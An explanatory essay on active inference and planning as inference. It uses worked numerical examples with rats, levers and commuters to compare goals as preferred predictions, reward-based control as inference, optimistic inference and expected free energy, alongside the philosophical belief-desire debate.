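# Goals as preferred predictions: active inference, planning as inference and the idea of machine desire

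## Beliefs, desires and the two ways of choosing an action

Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive and act, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators. An agent is anything that takes in observations and acts on its surroundings, such as an animal, a person or a robot. The theory belongs to a wider approach called planning as inference, in which an agent finds its actions by computing a probability distribution over them. In the machine learning version, control as inference, the agent computes which actions are probable given that things go well, as measured by reward. In active inference, the agent instead scores plans against a probability distribution over the observations it "expects" to get. This distribution fills the role of goals or desires in other theories, and reward has no special status.

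A hungry rat presses a lever for food. On the standard account, the rat wants food and believes that pressing the lever brings food. On the active inference account, the rat predicts that it will eat, its empty stomach contradicts the prediction, and it presses the lever to make the prediction true. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum describe a similar case, in which an agent in a dark room keeps expecting a full stomach even as it grows hungry, so it can remove the mismatch only by leaving the room to eat. Both accounts imply that the rat presses the lever, but they disagree about what internal states it needs in order to do so. It is not obvious that "predicts" means something different from "wants" here.

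### The Humean theory and direction of fit

The standard account goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions". Its modern form, the Humean theory of motivation, is the view that action needs both beliefs and desires, and that desires cannot be reduced to beliefs. For example, a rat that knows a lever delivers food but doesn't want food has no reason to press the lever.

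In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu (2009) argues that action requires a desire and, beyond that, only a belief about means and ends. Motivation grows with the strength of the desire and with how likely the agent thinks the action is to work. A rat should therefore be more motivated to press the lever when it is hungrier or more confident that pressing will bring food.

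"Desire" in this theory covers much more than craving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held view is that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways one believes are likely to bring it about. Rival views tie desire to pleasure, to things appearing good, to the pull of attention, or to learning from reward, so a creature could have desires under one definition but not another.

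Philosophers usually explain the difference between belief and desire by "direction of fit", and the standard example comes from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's basket does not match his list, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if it does not match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record, because a mismatch with the world calls for changing the belief, whereas desires are like the list, because a mismatch calls for changing the world.

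This picture has proved hard to turn into a definition. The philosopher Michael Smith proposed distinguishing beliefs from desires by how they function. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the agent has a perception to the contrary, whereas a desire for it tends to endure and to dispose the agent to bring it about. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, offer counterexamples for both belief and desire. Fred believes it will not rain, and he stays sure of this even after he sees enormous black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain. Sue wants the 49ers to win but stops caring when they start losing, although her state was a desire while it lasted.

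Sobel and Copp also argue that the test is circular. A perception removes a belief only if the agent takes the perception as evidence, and taking something as evidence is already a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is little sign of a consensus on the matter.

The rat's prediction persists despite the evidence of an empty stomach, and it moves the rat to the lever, so by Smith's test it looks like a desire, whatever a theorist calls it. But Fred's case is a reason not to classify it by its persistence alone.

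### Generative models and free energy

As *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* points out, "belief" in the technical literature means a probabilistic representation of something unknown, which need not be a belief in the cognitive sense. A small example with invented numbers shows how this works.

The rat's box has a food hopper, which is either full or empty. The rat cannot see inside, so whether the hopper is full is a hidden state. The rat can see a light, which is on with probability 0.9 when the hopper is full and 0.1 when it is empty. These probabilities are the likelihood. Before looking at the light, the rat gives a full hopper a probability of 1/4, which is its prior. The prior and likelihood together make up a generative model, a probability model of how hidden states produce observations. For an agent that acts, the model also covers how its actions change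 hidden states, for example that pressing the lever empties a full hopper.

Now the light comes on. The probability of "full, and light on" is 1/4 × 0.9 = 0.225, and that of "empty, and light on" is 3/4 × 0.1 = 0.075. The total probability of the light being on is therefore 0.3, and the probability that the hopper is full is now 0.225/0.3 = 3/4. This revised probability is called the posterior, and the calculation is Bayes' rule. The denominator here is a sum of two terms, but in a realistic model it runs over every possible combination of hidden causes and, as *Deep Active Inference and Scene Construction* notes, quickly becomes intractable.

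Variational inference is the standard way round this. The agent starts from an approximate belief, written *Q*, and improves it step by step. To know what counts as an improvement it needs some quantities from information theory:

- Surprise is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability, −ln *P*(*o*). For the light it is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. An elephant in an office has a very high surprise, whether or not anyone is startled.
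- Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution, and so measures uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69, and a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.56.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average of ln *Q* − ln *P*, weighted by *Q*. From the fair coin to the biased one it is 0.14, and in the other direction 0.13, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is zero when the two distributions match and never negative.

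Variational free energy, *F*, combines these. With *s* for the hidden state and *o* for the observation, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, derive it in two equivalent forms:

$$F = \sum_s Q(s)\,\ln\frac{Q(s)}{P(o,s)} = D_{KL}[\,Q(s)\,\|\,P(s|o)\,] - \ln P(o)$$

Free energy is the gap between the approximate belief and the Bayesian posterior, plus the surprise of the observation. Because the gap is never negative, free energy is an upper bound on surprise. The first form is the useful one in practice because it contains only *Q* and the generative model. An agent can lower *F*, and so approach the right posterior, without computing it.

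Suppose the rat sees the light but has not yet updated its belief, so *Q* still gives a full hopper 1/4. The gap is 0.55 and free energy is 0.55 + 1.20 = 1.75. As *Q* moves to 3/4, free energy falls to its minimum of 1.20. *Active Inference* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2017) splits the same quantity into complexity (how far the belief has moved from the prior) minus accuracy (how well it accounts for the observation, as an average log probability). A good belief therefore explains the light without moving further from the prior than it has to. At the rat's final belief, complexity is 0.55 and accuracy is −0.65, so free energy is again 1.20.

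The surprise of the light stayed at 1.20 throughout, because no change of belief can make an observation less surprising while the model and the observation stay fixed. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) points out that minimising free energy only lowers an upper bound on surprise. Papers on active inference often incorrectly state the stronger result, that it minimises surprise itself.

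Action can reduce surprise because it changes what the agent observes next. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2024), in *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior*, present perception and action as two ways of bringing predictions and data together, by revising the predictions or by changing the data. But under the model above, a dark light has probability 0.7 and a surprise of only 0.36, so a rat that acted merely to avoid surprise would have reason to break the bulb and keep the light dark.

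So the rat will not get fed if its model only describes the box. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston write in their 2022 textbook that the generative model must also specify the conditions the organism prefers, which gives the organism an "implicit optimism bias". The psychologist Lundh (2026), in *Book review*, doubts that this language fits simple creatures, since having beliefs about how likely events are seems to require more than a bacterium has. The optimism can enter the model in two ways. Older versions of the theory use optimistic priors, which are predictions of favourable states that resist revision. Newer versions keep a separate preference distribution and rank plans by a forward-looking score called expected free energy.

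### Reward, value and two kinds of control

Most computational work on choice instead uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. Reward is a number the agent receives after a step, and the agent aims to collect as much as possible over time. A policy specifies which actions to take. In reinforcement learning it is usually a rule that gives an action for each state, but in active inference it is more often a sequence of actions. The value of an action is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking it.

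An agent can arrive at values in two basic ways. Model-based control uses a model to work out the consequences of each action. Model-free control uses stored values or a learned policy instead. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, illustrate the difference with a commute by car. The model-based driver has learned that turning left leads to Cedar Street and that Cedar Street is the fastest way, while the model-free driver has learned only that turning left here is good.

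Put some made-up numbers on the junction. Left leads to Cedar Street, worth 10, and right leads to the main road, worth 7. The model-based driver must store where each turn leads and what each road is worth, and must put the two together at the moment of choice:

value of an action = sum over next states of [probability of that state × (reward there + best value available from there)]

The model-free driver stores just two numbers, 10 for left and 7 for right, and picks the larger. They come from experience. After each drive, a common learning rule called Q-learning moves the stored value part of the way towards what happened:

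new value = old value + α × (reward received + best value available next − old value)

Here α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. On an ordinary morning both drivers turn left, so an observer could not tell them apart.

Then roadworks cut the value of Cedar Street to 2, and both drivers hear about it on the radio. The model-based driver changes one entry and turns right that morning. The model-free driver cannot use the news, because none of the stored values connects "left" with Cedar Street. With α at 0.25, the value of left drops from 10 to 8 and then to 6.5, so right looks better only after two bad mornings. But the model-free method needs almost no computation to choose a turn, whereas a planner facing ten junctions with two turns each has 1,024 routes to consider.

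Although some dispute the match, psychologists often treat model-free control as the formal version of habit and use experiments such as the two-step task to separate it from planning. The boundary is not perfectly sharp. Morris and Cushman note that Q-learning itself involves a one-step lookahead, since it uses the best value available in the next state, and that there may be a spectrum between the two methods. The ends of the spectrum still clearly differ, because model-free control relies on values saved from experience while planning relies on a model.

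### The free energy principle

According to the free energy principle, any system that persists can be described as minimising variational free energy. The reasoning is that persisting means staying within a limited range of characteristic states, as a fish stays in water, and that states outside this range count as surprising for the system.

Active inference is a narrower theory than the free energy principle. It is about how agents perceive and act, and the two are easy to confuse because the same people developed both. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, compare the principle to the principle of least action in physics, which does not specify how to throw a ball. They accept that the free energy principle, as mathematics, is not falsifiable. Critics reject the comparison with physics, for example in the subtitle of *Forced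 Friends*. Data can, however, refute a specific generative model. If a rat behaves differently from a model of it, the model is wrong, but this does not refute the principle. Likewise, a model that fits the rat well is little evidence for the principle.

### Unification, desire, explanation

Three claims made for these theories need testing. The first is that habit and planning are two ways of carrying out a single kind of inference. The two drivers store different things and behave differently on the morning of the roadworks, so a common formula would have to account for those differences as well as for what they share. Practice has so far favoured planning. According to *Distributional Active Inference* (2026), most practical active inference agents remain model-based.

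Parr, Pezzulo and Friston write that their approach "replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief". If that is right, the Humean theory is wrong about any creature that works this way. Junker and colleagues answer that the newer versions of active inference do contain desires, stored separately from the agent's beliefs about the world. On that reading, the theory gives desire an exact mathematical form without eliminating it.

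The last claim is that the theories explain behaviour and do not merely redescribe it. Sajid and colleagues object that explaining behaviour by reward is circular. Someone goes to the café because coffee is rewarding, and the evidence that coffee is rewarding is that they go to the café. The same objection can be raised against preferred predictions. The rat pressed the lever because it predicted that it would eat, and the evidence that it predicted this is that it pressed the lever. Specifying the preferences independently of the behaviour would remove the circularity, but *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) reports that researchers have largely overlooked how to specify them.

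## Planning by asking which actions would explain success

When the light came on in the rat's box, Bayes' rule turned that observation into a belief about the hopper. Planning as inference applies the same rule to an observation the agent has not made. The agent supposes it has succeeded and works out which actions would best explain the success.

Suppose the box has a lever that brings food with probability 0.8 and a chain that brings food with probability 0.2. The rat has no initial preference, so each has a prior of 1/2. The probability of "lever, and food" is 1/2 × 0.8 = 0.4, and that of "chain, and food" is 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.1. Given food, the probability of the lever is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the rat had supposed that it would get no food, the same model would give the chain a probability of 0.8.

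### Goals as imagined observations

*Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (Attias, 2003) applied this idea to problems with several steps. Actions are hidden variables, like the fullness of the hopper, and have their own priors. The agent computes the posterior over actions given that it reaches a goal state within a set number of steps. The appeal was largely practical, because any technique for approximate inference could then be used for planning.

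In *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, Toussaint (2009) traces the idea to influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, uncertain events and payoffs. Researchers had replaced the payoff in these diagrams with a random "success event" whose probability was proportional to the payoff. Toussaint describes goals as "mental observations" of future events. For example, someone who walks past an advertisement for ice cream imagines eating one. This fixes that event in their model of the future, and inference then fills in the steps that lead to it. Toussaint adds the assumption, which does not follow from Bayes' rule, that the agent carries out an action when the posterior favours it.

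Attias's method also requires the planner to fix the number of steps in advance, although the ice cream could come at any time. A single pass of inference is not enough either, because the best action now depends on what the agent will do later. To address this, Toussaint considers many possible futures, in which the reward arrives at different times, and gives later arrivals less weight. The agent then alternates between inferring what probably happened if the reward arrived and adjusting its policy to make the reward more probable. Toussaint shows that this is equivalent to maximising expected future reward, with later rewards discounted. In simple problems the algorithm is very similar to a classical one called policy iteration, and Toussaint accepts that the new framework offers little there. Its advantages come in problems with many interacting variables or partly hidden states.

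### Reward as a yes-or-no event

Solway and Botvinick (2012), in *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference*, turned the approach into a theory of how people and animals plan. Rewards come in different sizes, and it is not obvious which size the agent should suppose it has received, since the largest may be out of reach. Solway and Botvinick therefore treat reward as an event that either happens or does not, and let the probability of the event stand for the size of the reward:

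probability of the reward event = 1/2 × (reward / largest reward + 1)

In one of Solway and Botvinick's simulations, a rat can press a left lever for food worth 2 or a right lever for food worth 1. The model converts these values into success probabilities of 1 and 0.75. With equal priors, the posterior for the left lever is 1/(1 + 0.75) = 0.57, so a rat that chose according to this posterior would press the worse lever 43% of the time. Solway and Botvinick have the agent repeat the inference, using each posterior as the next prior. The probability of the left lever rises to 0.64, then 0.70, and reaches about 0.95 after ten rounds. They prove that this procedure converges on the best policy. The procedure has the same form as standard models of perception, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold.

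A maze with two junctions shows why the repetition matters. Turning left leads to a choice between cheese (worth 4) and nothing, and turning right leads to a choice between carrots (worth 3) and water (worth 2). Before the rat has decided what it would do at the second junction, left is worth 2 on average and right 2.5. The inference therefore favors right at first, and switches to left only as the plan to take the cheese becomes more probable. Solway and Botvinick predict that people who have to answer quickly in such a problem will do worse than chance.

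The theory also predicts a kind of optimism. In a simulated experiment, a lever brings a preferred food with probability 0.05. The food is worth 2 and the largest reward in the model is 3, so the reward event has probability 0.833 with the food and 0.5 without it. Once the agent supposes that the reward event happened, the probability of the food becomes

(0.05 × 0.833) / (0.05 × 0.833 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.08

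The agent still chooses well. The probability of the reward event rises linearly with reward, so averaging these probabilities ranks the actions in the same order as averaging the rewards. But the agent overestimates its chances. Solway and Botvinick connect this to the "illusion of control". In one experiment, people were more confident of winning a draw when they had picked their own ticket. Psychologists already knew of this effect and had another explanation, that choosing makes people feel they control the outcome.

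Solway and Botvinick also proposed where in the brain this happens. They built a neural network that plans by inference and compared its units with neurons recorded in monkeys. Some units tracked the value of a particular action, as neurons in the striatum do, while others tracked the value of an offered or chosen juice, as neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex do. They assigned the units representing policies to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Activity in these units built up to a threshold, much as it does in neurons elsewhere in the brain when a monkey judges which way dots are moving.

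This is fairly weak evidence that brains reason backwards from reward. An earlier version of the theory, *Goal-directed decision making in prefrontal cortex*, assumed part of the mapping, namely that dorsolateral prefrontal neurons represent policies and orbitofrontal neurons represent rewards. Many other planning methods would also need to represent the values of actions and outcomes. Recordings from rats at choice points show activity that resembles running through future paths, but trying out each option mentally would explain this at least as well as reasoning backwards would. *Planning as inference* (Botvinick and Toussaint, 2012) acknowledged that most of the work so far had been theoretical and that the next step was to find predictions that would distinguish the theory from its rivals.

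### The optimality variable

Machine learning researchers mostly use the formulation that Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, set out. Each step has an optimality variable *O*, which is 1 if the step is optimal and 0 if it is not. Its probability depends on the reward *r* for taking action *a* in state *s*:

$$p(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t, a_t))$$

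A probability cannot be greater than 1, so every reward must be zero or below. This is a mild restriction, because if rewards have a maximum, the designer can subtract it from all of them. The two roads from the junction, with rewards of 10 and 7, then have rewards of 0 and −3. Their probabilities of being optimal are exp(0) = 1 and exp(−3) = 0.0498.

The exponential is convenient when there are many steps. The probability that every step is optimal is a product, and multiplying exponentials adds up the rewards inside them. The posterior for a whole trajectory τ, meaning a sequence of states and actions, is therefore

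$$p(\tau \mid O_{1:T} = 1) \propto \Big[\,p(s_1)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The bracketed part is how likely the world is to produce the trajectory given those actions, and the exponential is how good the trajectory is. If each action has only one possible result, the bracketed part is the same for every possible trajectory and only reward matters. With equal priors, the commuter's posterior for the better road is 1/(1 + 0.0498) = 0.95. Dividing all rewards by a number called the temperature changes how strongly the posterior favors higher rewards. At a temperature of 0.5, the worse road's reward becomes −6 and the better road's probability rises to 0.998.

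To find a policy, the agent works backwards from the last step, computing the probability that all remaining steps are optimal from each state and action. Levine writes the logarithm of this probability as *Q*, and the corresponding quantity for a state as *V*. When results are certain, and leaving aside a constant from the equal priors,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \ln\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

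where *s′* is the next state. This is almost the model-based driver's rule for valuing an action. The only difference is that *V* is a "soft" maximum over actions, slightly above the true one: for values of 10 and 7 it is 10.05. According to *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020), different ways of approximating the posterior correspond to different families of reinforcement learning algorithms.

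When results are uncertain, *V*(*s′*) in this formula becomes ln E[exp *V*(*s′*)], where E is the average over possible next states. Because the agent takes exponentials before averaging, one very good outcome can outweigh many bad ones.

### Counting on luck

A made-up choice shows how badly this can go wrong. A safe action has a reward of −3. A gamble has a reward of 0 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (−10) = −9. The safe action is clearly better on average. With equal priors, which cancel out, plain conditioning on success gives:

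- Safe action: exp(−3) = 0.0498
- Gamble: 0.1 × exp(0) + 0.9 × exp(−10) = 0.1 + 0.00004 = 0.10004
- Posterior for the gamble: 0.10004 / (0.10004 + 0.0498) = 0.67

The agent prefers the gamble, and making the bad outcome −1,000 instead of −10 would hardly change the answer. Given that the agent gambled and succeeded, the probability that it was lucky is 0.1/0.10004, or 0.9996. So 0.67 is the correct probability that a successful agent gambled. Using that probability to decide what to do is an error, known as optimistic inference, because the agent can choose to gamble but has no control over whether it wins.

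Levine traces the error to an implicit assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics (how states follow from actions) at a penalty for departing from the true odds. The remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed during inference, so that only the policy can change. The gamble then counts at its average reward:

- Safe action: exp(−3) = 0.0498
- Gamble: exp(−9) = 0.000123
- Posterior for the safe action: 0.0498 / (0.0498 + 0.000123) = 0.998

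Levine derives this from variational inference. The agent approximates the posterior with a distribution *q* over trajectories, in which the dynamics are the true ones and only the policy *q*(*a*|*s*) is free. A standard inequality gives a lower bound on the log probability of success:

$$\ln p(O_{1:T}) \;\geq\; E_q[\ln p(O_{1:T},\tau) - \ln q(\tau)] \;=\; E_q\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - \ln q(a_t\mid s_t)\Big] + \text{constant}$$

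The true dynamics appear in both *p* and *q*, so they cancel, leaving the expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, since the average of −ln *q* is entropy. An agent that maximises this bound seeks reward while keeping its choices as varied as it can, so it still gambles about once in 400 tries.

The bound is the negative of variational free energy, with success as the observation. In the example, plain conditioning lowers free energy to −ln(1/2 × 0.0498 + 1/2 × 0.10004) = 2.59. The agent with fixed dynamics can get no lower than 3.69, so it approximates the Bayesian posterior less closely, even though it makes better decisions. Its decisions are better because it uses information about which variables the agent controls, which the designer has to add to the inference.

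The entropy term also has side effects. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, considers an agent that can take a reward of 1 and finish, or take nothing and perhaps face the same choice again. An agent that values entropy gains something each time it faces the choice. If the chance of returning is 0.9, Tolpin's equations imply that it takes the reward on only about 22% of visits. Tolpin instead proposes inferring whole policies, without optimality variables, and setting the log probability of each policy by its expected reward. Under this method, the probability of taking the reward is 0.73 whatever the chance of returning, and the probability of the safe action in the gamble is 0.998.

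Optimistic inference also affects some systems that learn from data. The Decision Transformer, a neural network, learns to predict actions from past states and the total reward that followed. To get good behaviour, the user asks for actions that go with a high reward. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a simple gambling environment where this fails even with infinite data, because some of the high rewards came from lucky gambles. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a proof that such methods find the best policy only under strong conditions, including that chance plays almost no part in the outcome.

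### Which kind of inference is planning?

Papers on planning as inference have used "inference" to mean several different calculations. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) compares these calculations within one framework. They differ in whether they add up over possibilities or pick the best one.

| Kind of inference | Actions | Outcomes | Problem for planning |
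|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Adds up over all of them | Adds up over all of them | Counts bad later choices along with good ones |
| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | Picks the best sequence | Picks the single best case | Ignores everything else that could happen |
| Marginal MAP | Picks the best sequence | Adds up over all of them | Cannot react to events |
| Planning | Picks the best action for each state | Adds up over all of them | Seeks risk unless rewards simply add |

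Marginal MAP commits to a sequence of actions in advance. For example, a room might have two levers, one of which brings food, and a light that shows which one after a rat has entered. A rat that can react to the light always eats, whereas one that follows a fixed sequence eats half the time. Marginal MAP would therefore choose a lever elsewhere that works 70% of the time over this room.

The labels are not always easy to apply. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues cite Attias as an example of MAP inference, but the formula Toussaint gives for Attias's method sums over the intermediate states, which would make it marginal MAP.

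All four kinds maximise the same "energy" term, which covers rewards and dynamics, plus an entropy term that differs between them. For marginal inference and planning the entropy terms are

$$H_{\text{marginal}} = H(s_1) + \sum_t H(s_{t+1}, a_t \mid s_t), \qquad H_{\text{planning}} = H(s_1) + \sum_t H(s_{t+1}\mid a_t, s_t)$$

The difference between them, called the planning correction, is the sum of *H*(*a*|*s*), the entropy of the policy. Marginal inference rewards spreading probability over many actions, and the correction removes that reward. The agent then has no reason to randomise, so the value of a state depends on the best action available there. In the maze with two junctions, the corrected values are 4 for left, where the rat can get the cheese, and 3 for right, where it can get the carrots, instead of averages that include choices the rat would never make.

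It does not remove the reliance on luck by itself. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, say that the correction penalises plans that depend on fortunate states. In the gamble, though, there is only one decision, and picking the best action still means comparing 0.10004 with 0.0498, so the agent still gambles. Avoiding this takes a further parameter that Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues call λ. The agent multiplies rewards by λ before taking exponentials, and divides the logarithm of the result by λ afterwards:

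score of the gamble = (1/λ) × ln(0.1 + 0.9 × exp(−10λ))

The safe action scores −3 for any λ. The gamble scores −2.30 when λ is 1, −4.49 when it is 0.5 and −8.41 when it is 0.1, and its score approaches the true average of −9 as λ approaches zero. In the variational version, the penalty for departing from the true odds is divided by λ, so it becomes prohibitively large near zero. Fixing the dynamics, as Levine does, gives the same limit with the policy's entropy added back.

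MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference all give the same answer when each action has only one possible result, so the choice between them matters only when outcomes are random. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compared them on 5,000 small random problems. Their own algorithm only approximates planning inference, but when outcomes were highly random it chose better actions than even exact versions of the other types of inference. When outcomes were close to certain, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better. On six sets of tasks from a 2011 planning competition, their algorithm clearly beat a leading marginal MAP method only on the two with substantial randomness. They also built a problem in which the agent could give up reward to make reacting to events less necessary. Their algorithm reacted and earned 1, while the marginal MAP method gave up reward to avoid having to react and earned 0.33.

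### The goal as supposed evidence

If the rat stops supposing that it has got food, the probabilities of the lever and the chain go back to 1/2 each, because its model of the box describes what each action leads to without favouring either. The goal is supposed evidence added to this model, and the rewards determine how strongly that evidence favours one action over another.

Success is an unusual kind of evidence because it has not happened when the rat plans, whereas the light in the box really came on. If the lever brings nothing, the rat may revise its belief about the lever, but it will suppose success again the next time it plans. Levine also points out that one can delete the optimality variables and multiply the probability of each trajectory by the exponential of its reward, with the same results. The method therefore doesn't have to be described in terms of evidence, but someone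 still has to specify the reward function. Nuijten and colleagues use the same conversion in active inference, writing preferences as probabilities proportional to exponentiated rewards.

Optimistic inference happens when supposing success changes the agent's beliefs about the world as well as its choice of action. In the gamble, the supposition raised the probability of winning from 0.1 to 0.9996, which in a person would be wishful thinking. Fixing the dynamics prevents this by letting the goal influence the agent's actions but not its beliefs about the odds.

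## Goals as a distribution over preferred observations

An active inference agent predicts what each plan would lead it to observe, without first supposing that it has succeeded, and compares this prediction with a separate distribution over the observations it prefers. The preferences do not affect the prediction for a given plan, so preferring food does not make a rat overestimate how often a lever will deliver it.

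Suppose the rat's box now has two levers. The rat knows that one gives food with probability 0.7. The other is unfamiliar. Its probability of giving food is either 0.9 or 0.3, and the rat considers these equally likely. On average, the unfamiliar lever gives food with probability 0.6, which is worse than the known lever, but pressing it would give the rat evidence about which probability is correct.

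### Four tables and a loop

In the standard version of the theory, states, observations and actions come from finite lists, so the agent's model is a set of probability tables. Papers refer to the tables by letter:

- A gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. Food has probability 0.7 at the known lever, 0.9 at a generous unfamiliar lever and 0.3 at a stingy one.
- B gives the probability of each next state, with one table for each action. Pressing a lever takes the rat to that lever, but no action changes whether the unfamiliar lever is generous.
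- C gives the preferences. To begin with, it puts 0.8 on food and 0.2 on no food.
- D gives the probability of each state at the start, here 1/2 for generous and 1/2 for stingy.

*Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* sets up a maze task in much the same way. Moving changes the subject's location but not which arm is likely to hold the reward. Some models, such as the one in *A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation*, add a table E for habits. In *Active inference with reusable state-dependent value profiles*, Poschl (2026) sorts the components into beliefs (A, B and D) and values (C, E and the precision of the agent's choices), but notes that this division is a modelling choice.

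The agent then goes round a loop:

1. It infers the current state from what it has observed, by lowering variational free energy.
2. For each policy, it uses B to predict future states and A to predict the observations they would produce.
3. It scores each policy by comparing these predictions with C.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities, takes an action and receives a new observation.

Because policies are usually fixed sequences of actions, four actions and four steps already give 256 policies to score.

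### Expected free energy

The score is expected free energy, *G*, and lower is better. For one future step, with *Q* for the agent's predictions under policy π,

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}[\,Q(o|\pi)\,\|\,C(o)\,]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{E_{Q(s|\pi)}\big[H[P(o|s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

Risk measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. Ambiguity measures how uncertain the observation would still be if the agent knew the hidden state, averaged over the states the agent might be in. For a policy with several steps, the agent adds up the scores of the individual steps.

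The same quantity has a second form:

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{E_{Q(o|\pi)}[\ln C(o)]}_{\text{pragmatic value}} - \underbrace{E_{Q(o|\pi)}\big[D_{KL}[\,Q(s|o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s|\pi)\,]\big]}_{\text{information gain}}$$

Pragmatic value is the log probability of an observation under the agent's preferred distribution, averaged over the observations the agent predicts. Information gain is how much the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs about the hidden state.

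Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, prove that the two forms are equal. The KL divergence in the risk term is minus the pragmatic value, minus the entropy of the predicted observations. Substituting this into the first form gives

$$G(\pi) = -\text{pragmatic value} - \big(H[Q(o|\pi)] - \text{ambiguity}\big)$$

The bracket is the uncertainty about the observation that would disappear if the agent knew the state. It equals the information gain because, on average, learning the observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about the state by the same amount. This follows from Bayes' rule, by which *Q*(*s*|*o*,π)/*Q*(*s*|π) equals *P*(*o*|*s*)/*Q*(*o*|π).

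Champion and colleagues also warn that the notation can mislead, because many papers write *P*(*o*) both for the probability of an observation under the model and for the agent's preference for it. In the rat's box the two differ, since the rat predicts food from the unfamiliar lever with probability 0.6, while its preferences give food a probability of 0.8. Variational free energy has an agreed definition from which its other forms follow, but researchers have not settled which form of expected free energy is basic, or whether expected free energy can be derived from anything more basic.

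### Choosing between the levers

For the known lever, the risk is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.028. The ambiguity is the entropy of a 0.7 chance, which is 0.611. For the unfamiliar lever, the risk is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.105. The ambiguity is the average of 0.325 (if the lever is generous) and 0.611 (if it is stingy), which is 0.468.

| With 0.8 on food | Known lever | Unfamiliar lever |
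|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.028 | 0.105 |
| Ambiguity | 0.611 | 0.468 |
| Minus pragmatic value | 0.639 | 0.778 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.205 |
| Expected free energy | 0.639 | 0.573 |

The rat favours the unfamiliar lever although it predicts less food there. The same number is consistent with calling the rat curious, because it gives up some food for information, or averse to ambiguity, because a generous lever would be fairly predictable.

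If C puts 0.9 on food instead, the scores are 0.765 for the known lever and 0.779 for the unfamiliar one, so the rat favours the known lever. The stronger preference widens the gap in pragmatic value from 0.139 to 0.220, which now exceeds the information gain. That gain remains 0.205 because it does not depend on C. The rat switches from the unfamiliar lever to the known one when C puts about 0.886 on food.

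Suppose C assigns food a probability of 0.8 and the rat presses the unfamiliar lever. If food comes, the probability that the lever is generous rises to 3/4 and the lever's score improves to 0.404, so the rat favours it again. If no food comes, the probability falls to 1/8 and the score worsens to 1.003, so the rat returns to the known lever.

The rat values this information even when it can't use it. An agent that only wanted as much food as possible would press the known lever if it had one press left, and would try the unfamiliar lever only if it had at least four. An active inference rat whose preferred distribution gives food a probability of 0.8 favours the unfamiliar lever even on its last press. If that probability is 0.9 and the rat scores only the next press, it favours the known lever even with a hundred presses left.

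To get from scores to choices, the agent uses a softmax function:

$$P(\pi) = \frac{\exp(-\gamma\, G(\pi))}{\sum_{\pi'} \exp(-\gamma\, G(\pi'))}$$

Here γ is the precision of the agent's beliefs about policies, and it determines how closely the agent follows the scores. In the 0.8 case, the rat chooses the unfamiliar lever with probability 0.52 when γ is 1, 0.66 when it is 10 and 0.97 when it is 50. A low γ makes the rat try both levers more or less at random, whereas the information gain makes it favour the unfamiliar one.

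This rule applies to a single choice. In Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues' model, an agent partway through a task also lowers the probability of policies that explain its past observations badly. It then averages its predictions for the next observation across policies, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action that best fulfils this average prediction. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* uses a simpler rule, in which the agent adds up the probabilities of the policies that have each action as their next step and takes the action with the highest total.

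### The same levers, described differently

The information gain depends on how the modeller divides the world into states and observations. In the tables above, the lever is a hidden state and food is an uncertain observation. The modeller could instead treat the arrival of food as part of the state, which the rat then sees perfectly. The chances of food stay the same, but no ambiguity remains, so the scores are just the risks, 0.028 and 0.105. The rat now favours the known lever, although neither the levers nor C has changed. This is because seeing whether food has come now counts as information about the state, and both levers provide a lot of it.

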